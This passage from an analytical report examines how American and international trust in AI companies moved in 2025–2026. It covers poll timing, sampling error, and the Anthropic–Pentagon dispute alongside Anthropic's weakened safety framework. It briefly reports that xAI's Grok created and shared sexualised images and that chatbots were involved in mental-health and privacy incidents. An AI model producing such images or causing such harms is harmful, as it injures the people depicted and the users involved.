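Growing use could explain the rise in trust during 2025, but not the fall after October, when use was still higher than a year earlier. Morning Consult found that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. People who do not use AI are about 20 points more likely than others to have no opinion of any given brand, so people who start using AI may also start to trust it. NORC (2026), a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that the share of adults using AI daily in their personal lives grew from 15% in April 2025 to 21% in November, but hardly changed between August and November. If trust had simply followed use, it should have levelled off rather than fallen.

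Fear for jobs grew at roughly the same time as trust fell. Besides the 14-point rise in Quinnipiac's poll, the share of employed Americans concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete went from 21% to 30%. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13 points, more than in any other age group, while their trust in businesses fell by 10. This is good circumstantial evidence that worry about jobs reduced trust, but it does not show that it did, since young people who had come to dislike AI companies for another reason might also expect the worst about jobs.

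Laughlin pointed to the news of late 2025, when large technology companies blamed AI for layoffs, leading chatbots were involved in mental-health and privacy incidents, and AI-generated deepfakes spread further. His argument rests on timing, because Morning Consult did not ask people why they had changed their minds. But widespread bad news about AI would explain why trust in most brands fell at once, and why trust in AI overall fell too. The share of Americans who told Morning Consult that they did not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026.

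xAI's loss also looks more like a response to a scandal than to a document. The sexualised images that Grok created and shared provoked outrage in Slingshot Strategies' interviews, whereas xAI's December revision made only four changes to a framework that few people had read. For judging whether trust follows conduct, this is not a failure of the public. Letting a chatbot publish such images is evidence of how carefully a company controls its products, and arguably better evidence than the text of its safety framework. Trust in xAI may have tracked what the company did while ignoring what it promised.

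### Party

Democrats account for most of the decline since October 2025. Their net trust in the ten brands fell from more than 12 points to 7.4 by April 2026, the steepest reversal in Morning Consult's series. Republicans' net trust stayed near 18, close to its mid-2025 level.

The Harris Poll's reputation scores show the same split for individual companies over a longer period. In 2024 OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and in 2026 it was 12 points higher, Axios reported. The gap also grew for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. These companies have very different safety policies, and some are not known for AI models, so a common political cause is more plausible than five separate reactions to policy. Axios suggested that President Trump's embrace of the industry may have reassured Republicans. If so, they used the shortcut Downs described, relying on a politician's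 opinion instead of knowledge of the company.

Anthropic is the exception, with a gap of 1 point. Its dispute with the Trump administration may have kept Republicans from warming to it as they did to its rivals. But the company was new to the ranking in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), so there is no earlier gap to compare. The Harris Poll also finished its interviews on 3 March, only a week after the policy rewrite.

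Overall confidence in AI can stay steady while the two parties move in opposite directions. In late 2024 the National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by Rutgers University, found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, while overall confidence barely changed, at 46%. The sample of more than 5,000 people came from online panels, which are less reliable than random samples for estimating levels of confidence, but the method is unlikely to explain a reversal this large.

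Gallup's results do not fit this pattern. Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI fell from 41% to 35% between May 2025 and May 2026, the largest drop of any political group, which narrowed their lead over Democrats. The results may differ because the surveys ask about different things, since a Republican can like OpenAI more than before and still distrust an employer or insurance company with AI. The partisan gap therefore concerns views of AI brands and AI itself, and may not extend to trust in everyone who uses the technology.

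Democrats and Republicans have not moved apart on regulation. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans favoured strict regulation of AI, so most Republicans support it despite their greater confidence.

### The same policies in other countries

OpenAI and Google apply largely the same safety frameworks everywhere, so if the frameworks drove trust, it should have moved in roughly the same direction in most countries. Morning Consult compared net trust in ChatGPT in 15 countries in April 2025 and April 2026. OpenAI had loosened its framework for all 15 at the start of that period. Net trust rose in 12 of them, by as much as 11 points in Indonesia, 9.9 in India and 8.2 in Brazil, and fell in the United States (−1.4), Canada (−3.1) and Australia (−6.5).

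The British results weaken the argument that the policy mattered only where the press reported on it, and that most of this coverage was in English. British newspapers cover American AI companies closely, yet net trust in ChatGPT rose there by 4.6 points, about as much as in France or Sweden. British opinion of AI has also improved over a longer period. Ipsos has polled about 30 countries each year since 2022 on whether AI products do more good than harm, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows agreement rising by 5 points in Great Britain by 2025, 10 in France and 12 in Germany. Laughlin describes the English-speaking world as distrustful, which fits the level of trust in Britain better than its recent rise.

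Trust in Gemini rose in all 15 countries, by 0.5 points in Canada, 6 in the United States and 31.2 in Vietnam. The gains varied so much that local conditions must have mattered a great deal. Something Google did everywhere could in principle have contributed too, but nothing in its safety record over that year obviously explains the rise.

One of those conditions is how much people use AI. In Japan the shares of people using ChatGPT and Gemini each grew by about 15.6 points in a year, and trust rose closely alongside. Americans also used AI more, but their trust in ChatGPT slipped, so greater use does not raise trust everywhere. Expectations about jobs may partly explain the difference. Stanford HAI reports a separate 2025 survey, by Ipsos and Google, in which 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expected AI to eliminate jobs, while more than 60% of people in India, Japan and South Korea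 expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed. Trust in ChatGPT rose in India and South Korea and fell in the United States and Canada. Four countries are too few to prove the link, but job expectations differ between them, while OpenAI's safety framework is the same in all four.

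## How late and how precisely polls can show a change

In 2026, pollsters published surveys of Americans about AI between a week and six months after the last interview. Yearbooks and articles repeated some of the results for many months more. Anyone who dates public opinion by when a poll was published can easily mistake opinion from before a policy change for opinion after it.

### From interview to reader

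Pew Research Center (2026) finished the interviews for its February survey the day before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but published the results only on 17 June, the date on its *Methodology* (2026). A reader in June could easily have mistaken them for the public's reaction to the weaker pledge.

Publication delays vary even within one organisation. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed Americans about AI twice in 2026. It took 48 days to publish the first wave, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 22 days for the second.

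| Survey | Interviews | Published | Days after the last interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March 2026 | 30 March 2026 | 7 |
| Morning Consult's tracker (daily interviews, mostly monthly averages) | up to 30 April 2026 | 10 May 2026 | 10 |
| Annenberg, second wave | 16 June–19 July 2026 | 10 August 2026 | 22 |
| Caltech | 13–20 March 2026 | 27 April 2026 | 38 |
| Axios Harris Poll | 13 February–3 March 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 77 |
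| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | 17 June 2026 | 114 |
| Anthropic | 1 November–11 December 2025 | 12 June 2026 | 183 |
| Ipsos, as reported in Stanford HAI's yearbook | 21 March–4 April 2025 | 2026 | at least 272 |

The last column shows only part of the measurement lag, because a change in belief is not measured until the next survey. Gallup and Bentley University interviewed people from 4 to 11 May 2026 for their yearly poll, so a fall in trust on 12 May would not show up until the 2027 poll. If changes are equally likely at any time of year, the average wait for a yearly poll is six months, plus the delay before publication.

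A tracker avoids that wait, but people who rely on its published reports may still learn of a change months late. Laughlin's report, published in May 2026, included interviews done as recently as ten days before, but anyone relying on it learned only then that trust in AI brands had peaked the previous October.

The Harris Poll also interviewed people both before and after Anthropic's policy change. Its published scores combine the two periods, with about 58% of the ratings coming from before 24 February if Harris interviewed at a steady pace. Harris had picked the 100 companies from nominations it collected in December 2025. It also changed its scoring for 2026, dropping growth, innovation, values and good causes and adding relevance. Axios (2026) reported that this moved overall scores by only 0.1 points on average, but individual companies' scores may have risen or fallen by more.

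Yearbooks add the longest delays. Ipsos posted its 30-country survey in June 2025, and Stanford HAI's yearbook reported it again in 2026. The same yearbook says 64% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, a figure from Pew interviews in August 2024. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) found 71%. Other writers then repeat the yearbook's figures. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a 2026 post by the research firm Second Raven, cited Stanford's finding that 73% of experts but 23% of the public expected AI to be good for jobs. The public's answers came from the same August 2024 interviews and were at least 16 months old.

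Pew released its June 2026 survey in instalments in July, in August and on 16 September. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), a comparison of five surveys for Our World in Data, appeared on 16 November, 141 days after Pew's last interview. Its newest figures for one of the five came from the June survey. It lists the interview dates in a note, so a careful reader can correct for the delay.

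### How large a change has to be

Suppose 50% of people in a poll of 1,000 trust a company, and three months later 46% of a new sample of 1,000 do. It takes three steps to work out whether chance could explain the drop.

1. The standard error of one poll, the typical distance between its result and the true figure, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.58 percentage points.
2. Both polls have this error, so the standard error of the difference between them is √(1.58² + 1.58²), or 2.24 points.
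3. If opinion has not changed, the difference will stay within 1.96 × 2.24 = 4.4 points in 95% of cases.

The 4-point drop is just inside the 4.4-point margin, so two polls of 1,000 people are not quite enough to distinguish it from chance. The margin is smaller when few people trust the company. In Anthropic's survey, around 15% trusted AI companies with decisions, and at that level the margin is 3.1 points.

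A change can also be real and go undetected. Statisticians use the term power for the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. When trust really falls by 4 points, two polls of 1,000 have a power of about 43%, so they will miss the fall more often than they find it. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of people needed in each poll is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / d²

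where d is the change as a fraction. The 1.96 sets the 95% threshold, the 0.84 is the extra room needed for 80% of results to clear it, and each 0.25 is the variance of one poll's answers when opinion is evenly split. For a change of 2 points, this gives 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0004 = 9,800 people in each poll. For 4 points it gives 2,450, because doubling the change cuts the required sample to a quarter. A fall of 2 points is what happens when a tenth of adults hear of a weakened policy and trust among them drops by 20 points, so a pollster would need 19,600 interviews to have a good chance of seeing it.

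Weighting raises these numbers further. Some groups are harder to reach, so pollsters count the answers of those they do reach more heavily. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that this reduces bias but makes the results vary more, an increase called the design effect. Annenberg's second wave had 1,320 respondents and a design effect of 1.67, which made it about as precise as a simple random sample of 790. With the same design effect, the margin for a change between two polls of 1,000 grows from 4.4 to 5.7 points, and detecting a 2-point change takes about 16,400 people in each poll. Langer Research's online calculator, *MoE Machine*, does this arithmetic for any two samples.

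Weighting considerably reduces the precision of even Anthropic's survey of 51,993 people. The simple formula gives a margin of error of 0.43 points, but Anthropic reports 0.6, which implies a design effect of about 2. The company aimed for roughly 1,000 interviews in most states regardless of population, so the weights have to reduce the influence of small states considerably. Two surveys like this could still detect a one-point change. Anthropic plans to repeat the survey regularly, although the first round took the longest of any in the table to reach the public directly from the pollster.

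Net trust is noisier than the share who trust a company because a person who moves from trust to distrust counts twice. In Pew's election example, a candidate's lead grows by 3 points between two polls that each have a 3-point margin of error, but the margin for the change in the lead is 8 points. The margin is a little smaller for trust questions because many people have no opinion. With OpenAI's spring 2026 figures of 32% trust and 23% distrust, net trust would have to change by about 6.5 points between two simple random samples of 1,000 to exceed the margin of error.

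### What averages and yearly gaps hide

A daily tracker could in principle show a reaction within days, but it interviews too few people each day. If Morning Consult collects 5,000 answers about a brand in a month, it has about 170 a day, with a margin of error of nearly 8 points. Pollsters usually average over a month or a quarter, which makes each figure steadier but blurs any brief change.

Suppose 40% of adults trust a company until 24 February, when news of a weaker policy cuts the share to 34%. After two weeks it returns to 40%. The February average is 38.9%, the March average is 38.3% and the average for the whole quarter is 39.1%. The 6-point fall appears in these averages as a dip of less than 2 points, which even 5,000 interviews a month could not reliably distinguish from chance. The same data could show the fall clearly if the pollster compared the two weeks before 24 February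 with the two weeks after, because the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.8 points. For a brand with only 700 interviews a month, the margin would be about 7.5 points, too wide to detect the fall.

Comparing one April with the next has the opposite problem. Each figure may be precise, but the comparison misses any change in between, such as the October 2025 peak in trust in AI brands. Yearly comparisons remove seasonal effects, so they help show slow trends, but they are nearly useless for timing a reaction.

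In Pew's longest series, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by early August 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% in each summer survey since. The 14-point rise is far too large to be chance, but it could have happened at any time in the 225 days between the two rounds of interviews, so the series cannot show which event people were reacting to.

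### What the question asks

Pollsters who interview similar people in the same season can get very different answers because they ask different questions. Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, and in each, more people were negative about AI than positive. The sizes of these groups varied a great deal, partly because some pollsters offered a middle answer. The table shows three of the five surveys, and the middle answer for Annenberg's comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

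| Survey | What it asked about | Positive | Middle answer | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | more good or more harm in daily life | 34% | none | 55% |
| Annenberg, June–July | effect on the United States over ten years | 18% | 35% | 39% |
| Pew, June | excitement or concern about AI in daily life | 9% | 37% | 52% |

Quinnipiac and Pew found nearly the same share of negative answers, but Quinnipiac found almost four times as many positive ones. Many people who pick "more good" when they have to choose a side would apparently choose the middle if they could. The questions also differ in topic, so the middle answer may not account for the whole gap. Pew's positive share, measured with identical wording, was 10% in June 2025 and 9% in June 2026. Comparing Quinnipiac's 34% from March with Pew's 9% from June would instead make enthusiasm for AI appear to have fallen sharply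 in three months.

Even small changes in a question's wording are worth checking. In 2021 Pew began with a definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". From 2022 it asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". The share who were mainly concerned went from 37% to 38%, so the new wording probably made little difference to that answer, though a real change in opinion could have offset its effect.

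It matters what a poll asks people to trust an AI developer to do. Morning Consult asks about doing "the right thing", Pew about developing AI responsibly, and Anthropic about making decisions on how society develops and uses AI. None of them asks whether a company will keep its published safety promises, the belief that a policy change should affect most directly.

Where AI companies rank also depends on which other choices a poll offers. They came last of the five institutions in Anthropic's survey. When Morning Consult asked Americans whom they trusted to use AI responsibly, it offered 16 choices, including respondents themselves, their families and Hollywood. AI companies ranked near the middle, and the federal government came last.

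Pollsters also differ in how they count people without an opinion. Anthropic includes "don't know" answers in its percentages, which lowers its trust figures. Morning Consult reports that 37% of Americans who are aware of xAI distrust it, placing it among the five most distrusted of more than 3,000 brands. Among all adults, 11% distrust it. If a scandal makes more people aware of xAI, distrust could rise among all adults while staying the same among those who know the company.

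Gallup found some of these problems before it began asking about AI in more than 140 countries. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain in late 2025. When interviewers asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried, many refused to choose, and one woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup replaced the choice with a yes-or-no question about each feeling. It also decided to ask first whether people had heard of AI, and to skip the attitude questions for those who had not.

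Respondents can have different things in mind when they answer the same question at different times. In October 2025, the firm Second Raven put an Ipsos question to 500 American adults, asking whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking about. Among those who considered only their own use, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who considered at least some effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. The sample is small, and the firm has an interest in showing that ordinary polls fall short. Still, a month of headlines about layoffs could lead people to think about society instead of their own chatbot use, and trust in every AI company might drop even if no one had learned anything about a safety policy.

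Polls also differ in how they recruit people. Roser left out polls of people who sign up to take surveys online, because their results can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel. Much of the polling about named AI companies, including YouGov's and Morning Consult's, uses people who signed up. These polls are most useful for tracking changes within one pollster's series, since the same bias may affect every round, and least useful for comparison with surveys of randomly recruited people.

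### Interviewing the same people before and after

One inexpensive method is to use a survey that was already under way when an event occurred, and compare people interviewed before the event with those interviewed after it. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández describe this method in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* and apply it to the Charlie Hebdo attack in Paris in January 2015, which happened during interviews for the European Social Survey. Events often happen during surveys that cover many countries because the interviews can take a long time. Pew Research Center, for example, needs more than eight weeks in some places for its global survey.

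In principle, anyone with the raw data could compare Harris's ratings of Anthropic from before and after 24 February 2026. But the method works only if nothing else affected the ratings at the same time, and Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was in the news that week. It also assumes that nobody picked the date with public opinion in mind, but a company chooses when to publish a revision and can release it on a busy news day. Even without these problems, the method often finds effects that don't exist. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, on surveys from 40 countries. The standard calculations found an effect more than twice as often as the 5% they should allow.

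Comparing a poll taken before an event with one taken after it has similar weaknesses. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, identify four sources of error: the two samples may contain different kinds of people, other things may have changed between the polls, some people may have reacted before the event, and people may answer less candidly in one round than in the other. Interviewing the same people twice (a panel) removes the first source of error and makes the comparison more precise, because much of the variation between people cancels out.

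Annenberg's two 2026 waves show that following the same people measures change more precisely than comparing full samples. Of the 1,330 people in the first wave, 1,241 also took part in the second. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by about 12 points, with a margin of 4.8 points when Annenberg compared the two full samples and 3.6 when it followed the same individuals. People's answers in the two waves correlated at between 0.55 and 0.66. If trust in a company were about that stable, detecting a 2-point change would take roughly 3,900 people interviewed twice, instead of 9,800 in each of two separate polls, before allowing for weighting.

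To measure how long trust takes to adjust, a pollster would need a panel already running when a policy changes, because companies rarely announce revisions in advance. The panel would answer the same trust questions about once a month. After a dated change, the pollster would survey the same people within two weeks, and again after one, three and six months, since news can take that long to spread. If trust among those who had heard of the change fell by the first follow-up and stayed down, the lag would be short. If it fell only at three months, the lag would be long, and the answers about awareness would show whether people had heard late or had heard early and taken time to react.

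Asking people whether they have heard that a company weakened its policy tells them that it did. The trust question therefore has to come first, and the awareness question should go to a different random part of the panel each time. It would also help to ask about an invented policy change, much as Caltech's researchers put an invented company on their list, to see how many people claim to have heard of things that never happened.

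If pollsters record who has heard of the change, they could detect a reaction even with a modest panel. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have heard of it. The margin of error for the change in their trust would be about 13 points even if their answers in the two rounds were unrelated, so a 20-point fall would be detectable. Two separate polls don't allow a proper comparison, because people who follow AI news may have trusted the company more or less than others to begin with, and only a panel includes their earlier answers.

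The pollster would also ask about a company that did not change its policy. If trust in the first company fell by 5 points and trust in the comparison company by 3, the best estimate of the policy's effect would be 2 points, and the other 3 would be due to whatever was affecting AI companies generally. This estimate would be too low if people blamed the whole industry when one company weakened its policy, because the comparison company's loss would then be part of the effect. Asking about a well-known company outside AI would help show whether this had happened.

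Panels also have drawbacks. People who have answered a question before may repeat their earlier answer, which would hide a real change, or may start following the news because of the survey. Bertoli and colleagues propose a modified panel for cases where the first interview could affect the second. A simpler check is to leave some randomly chosen members out of the early rounds, then see whether their first answers match those the other members give in the same round.

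No one appears to have published a study of this kind about AI developers. Annenberg has the panel, but it asked about data centres, regulation and AI's expected effects, not about the companies. Two polls covered Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a Morning Consult survey for a technology-policy think tank, was published on 26 February, and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) interviewed voters from 8 to 12 March. The think tank's poll asked how much people had heard, but both pollsters interviewed each person only once, so they had no earlier answers to compare. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues listed the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in research on public opinion of AI.

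Pew came close by accident, because its well-timed February survey used a standing panel whose members it can contact again. The survey asked about American AI companies in general, so Pew has no earlier answer about Anthropic alone. Pew could still ask the same people the same question, but after so many months their answers would show more about how far trust had moved than about when it moved.

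## February and March 2026: a weakened pledge and a public refusal in the same week

On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety framework, which weakened one of its safety commitments. At the Pentagon the same day, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5:01 p.m. on Friday to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused, keeping another safety commitment despite heavy pressure. By the weekend, Claude was the top free iPhone app in the United States.

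### The week, day by day

The contract at stake was worth $200 million. *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) dates most of the events below, and *How talks between Anthropic and the US Defense Department fell apart*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express, covers the final hours.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic publishes version 3.0 and drops its promise to pause. Hegseth gives Amodei his ultimatum. |
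| 25 February | The press reports the dropped promise. Morning Consult interviews Americans about the Pentagon dispute. |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses the Pentagon's terms. |
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth calls the company a supply-chain risk 13 minutes after the deadline. That night OpenAI announces its own Pentagon agreement. |
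| 28 February | OpenAI publishes its terms. Claude reaches first place in Apple's US chart of free apps. |
| 2 March | OpenAI adds limits on surveillance to its agreement. |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives the formal letter naming it a supply-chain risk. |
| 8–12 March | Change Research interviews voters about the dispute. |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues the government in two courts. |

Anthropic's refusal was narrower than much of the commentary suggested. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), Amodei (2026) objected to using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. He supported foreign intelligence work and partly autonomous weapons, and wrote that even fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical, though current AI was too unreliable for them. He offered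 to keep supplying the military for all other uses.

The two sides came close to a deal on Friday. According to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans, including their locations and browsing histories. Anthropic demanded a legally binding guarantee against this, and the Pentagon refused.

OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon had been reported by the evening of Friday 27 February in Washington, though accounts of the week often date it to 28 February. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) is timestamped 3:12 a.m. UTC on the 28th. Saturday was therefore the first full day on which users could react. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI listed the same two limits as Anthropic and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions.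 It argued that its contract had more guardrails than Anthropic's because its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and staff involved.

The contract nonetheless allowed "all lawful purposes", and its surveillance clause ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On Monday 2 March OpenAI added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially bought personal data. Anthropic's talks had failed on this point. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday", according to MLex's *OpenAI amends US defense contract that CEO deems 'rushed' in retrospect* (2026).

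People who deleted ChatGPT on Saturday over surveillance were therefore objecting to a real gap in the contract, whether or not they had read it. The amendment came three days after the announcement, so OpenAI's policy may have followed public opinion. But some OpenAI employees had also criticised the deal, and their objections may have mattered more than the customers'.

### What Anthropic removed from its framework, and what it kept

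GovAI compared the versions and found that Anthropic had also weakened other commitments, which got less publicity than the promise to pause. Protecting model weights against theft by hostile states, for example, had been a future requirement for Anthropic and became a recommendation to the whole industry.

Anthropic had also promised that once a model could do the job of one of its entry-level researchers, the company would make a detailed case that the risks were acceptable. It dropped both the promise and that threshold. A model meets the remaining threshold for automated research if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

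Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, such as the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. An appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also still commits the company to delay development in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good.

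Anthropic no longer promises to pause while less careful rivals press ahead, a situation it thinks likely enough to prepare for. Its two remaining promises also depend on its own judgement of its competitors, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to judge them.

The old promise's exception for careless rivals had also widened. The first version, from 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection, but required it to acknowledge the danger openly and press the US government to act. Anyone who believed in early 2026 that Anthropic would pause whatever its rivals did was relying on a version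 of the policy that had been replaced 16 months earlier.

### What it added

Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe what the company's models can do, which safeguards it uses, how large the overall risk is, and whether the benefits justify it. The reports also cover models that only Anthropic's staff can use, if these pose significantly greater risks than the public ones. GovAI knew of no other leading developer that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Anthropic must also maintain a public roadmap of safety goals and report whether it meets them, although it can change the goals.

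Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has reached the two-years-in-one threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's own executives, board or trustees decide whether it has removed that much. Reviewers see a nearly complete report, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and have 30 days to publish their comments. No model required such a review in February, but Anthropic was already testing the process.

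These additions protect people only indirectly. At best, people can learn from a risk report that a model is dangerous, and they would then have to persuade someone else to stop it.

### Anthropic's reasons and the specialists' verdicts

Anthropic's main reason was a collective-action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its influence. Anthropic also cited slow government action and a political climate opposed to regulation. Some of the old requirements might have been impossible for one company to meet alone. RAND, for example, had judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

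According to GovAI, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. This is the most persuasive of the arguments, because a promise that discourages a company from admitting danger can leave outsiders worse informed than no promise at all.

GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, viewed the update rather negatively at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought an honest statement of what Anthropic would do was better than a commitment it would break, and they valued the new reports. They had already doubted that the company would ever pause. Still, they expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worried other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They also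 noted that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on 1 April, is harsher. It praises Anthropic's candour but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, and it cites evidence of how firmly staff had presented them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had earlier told a critic that the conditions for pausing "are very clear". Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated its limits clearly, not that they would never change.

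Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, defended the new version as an improvement. He also wrote that the company and many of its staff had made the commitments sound much more ironclad in 2023 and 2024 than they proved to be, and that this "merits criticism". According to Thomas, staff could follow early discussion of something like version 3 by January 2025, and near-final drafts for at least three months before publication. People who joined Anthropic in 2025 because of the pause promise may have relied on a commitment that colleagues were already discussing replacing.

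Specialists who knew about both the pledge and the Pentagon dispute tended to judge them separately. The writer Garrison Lovely credited Anthropic with "standing up to authoritarianism" and, in the same post, called self-regulation a farce. The 1 April commentary also credits the company for its stand, and suggests putting more hope in stands companies take now than in those they promise to take later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, had no need to revise his view of the policy, because he had never given it "the faintest, tiniest credence".

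These are the views of a few people who follow the subject closely, but they show that someone who had the facts could adjust their trust quickly and with discernment.

### What app users did

The best-known evidence of a wider reaction comes from firms that estimate how people use apps. Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off* collected several of the figures, and Lee (2026) published others for the analytics firm Sensor Tower in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*.

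| Measure | Producer | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the US iPhone chart | Apple, tracked by Sensor Tower | how an app's recent popularity compares with that of other free apps | Claude: 131st on 30 January, 1st on 28 February |
| Downloads on 1 March | Similarweb | estimated new installations in one day | Claude: 185,510, up 69% in a day; ChatGPT: 312,210, up 4% |
| Uninstalls on 28 February | Sensor Tower | estimated US deletions in one day, compared with the day before | ChatGPT: up 295% |
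| Narrative score, 20 February to 4 March | Pulsar | how positive the tracked conversation about a company is, out of 100 | Anthropic: 61.2 before the deal, 63.9 after; OpenAI: 55.5 before, 49.3 after |

The 295% figure means that nearly four times as many people deleted ChatGPT on Saturday as on Friday. It does not show what share of users left, because Sensor Tower did not publish the number of deletions. If 10,000 Americans deleted the app on an ordinary day, for example, a 295% rise would bring that to 39,500, about 0.2% of the more than 20 million people who use the app daily by Similarweb's estimate.

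Press reports compared the jump with a normal rise of 9% a day. That figure cannot mean steady growth, which would have multiplied uninstalls thirteenfold in a month, so it is presumably an average of daily ups and downs. More usefully, the same source reported that uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March ran at three times the average of the previous 30 days, so the reaction lasted at least four days.

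Reaching first place is weak evidence of how many people use Claude, because an app that many people are installing for the first time can pass one that most people already have. Most of the climb also came before the dispute, and Claude spent much of February in or near the top 20. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude is suddenly the most popular iPhone app following Pentagon feud*, pointed to other causes, including a Super Bowl advertisement that mocked OpenAI. On the Friday of the ultimatum, Anthropic also released a feature that made it easier to move chat history to Claude from another chatbot. ChatGPT remained first in Google's app store, where Claude was fourth.

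Analytics firms disagree about when Claude first passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads. Sensor Tower estimated that this happened on Monday 2 March. *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts* (Singh, 2026) reports that Appfigures put it on Saturday 28 February. Similarweb's figures still have Claude 41% behind on Sunday 1 March, if they cover the United States, as Digiday's wording implies. The firms also disagree about ChatGPT's downloads that Sunday, with Similarweb finding a 4% rise and Sensor Tower a 5% fall.

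All of the firms found a sharp rise for Claude, which makes it the most reliable finding. By Sensor Tower's estimates, Claude's US downloads doubled between Thursday and Saturday, its daily users rose by about 27% between Thursday and Sunday, and its in-app subscription revenue rose by 60% in two days. The rise in revenue suggests more than curiosity. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose by 9% over the same two days. General interest in chatbots or people leaving ChatGPT could explain a 9% rise, but not a doubling.

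Pulsar's scores moved in the same direction but by less. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grew from 5.7 points to 14.6 (Digiday gives the first gap as 4, which doesn't match its own figures). OpenAI's score fell 6.2 points, about 70% of the change, and Anthropic's rose 2.7, so OpenAI's decision to sign seems to have affected the conversation more than Anthropic's refusal did. The scores describe people who discuss AI companies online, who are probably more engaged and opinionated than most.

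Anthropic's rise from 61.2 to 63.9 also doesn't show that the dropped promise did no harm. The pre-deal period, which began on 20 February, included the first three days of news about the revision, so any damage in those days would already have lowered the starting score.

### What the polls asked

Two pollsters asked about the dispute at quite different times. Morning Consult interviewed 1,976 adults for ITIF on 25 February, the day before Amodei's public refusal and two days before Trump and Hegseth acted. Of those adults, 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and 12% had heard a lot. Among those who knew of it, 50% thought penalising Anthropic would be government overreach and 35% thought it necessary for national security.

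Change Research interviewed 1,541 registered voters online from 8 to 12 March, after the designation. It first told them that Anthropic's rules limit military uses to prevent misuse and that Hegseth believed AI companies had a duty to support national defence without conditions.

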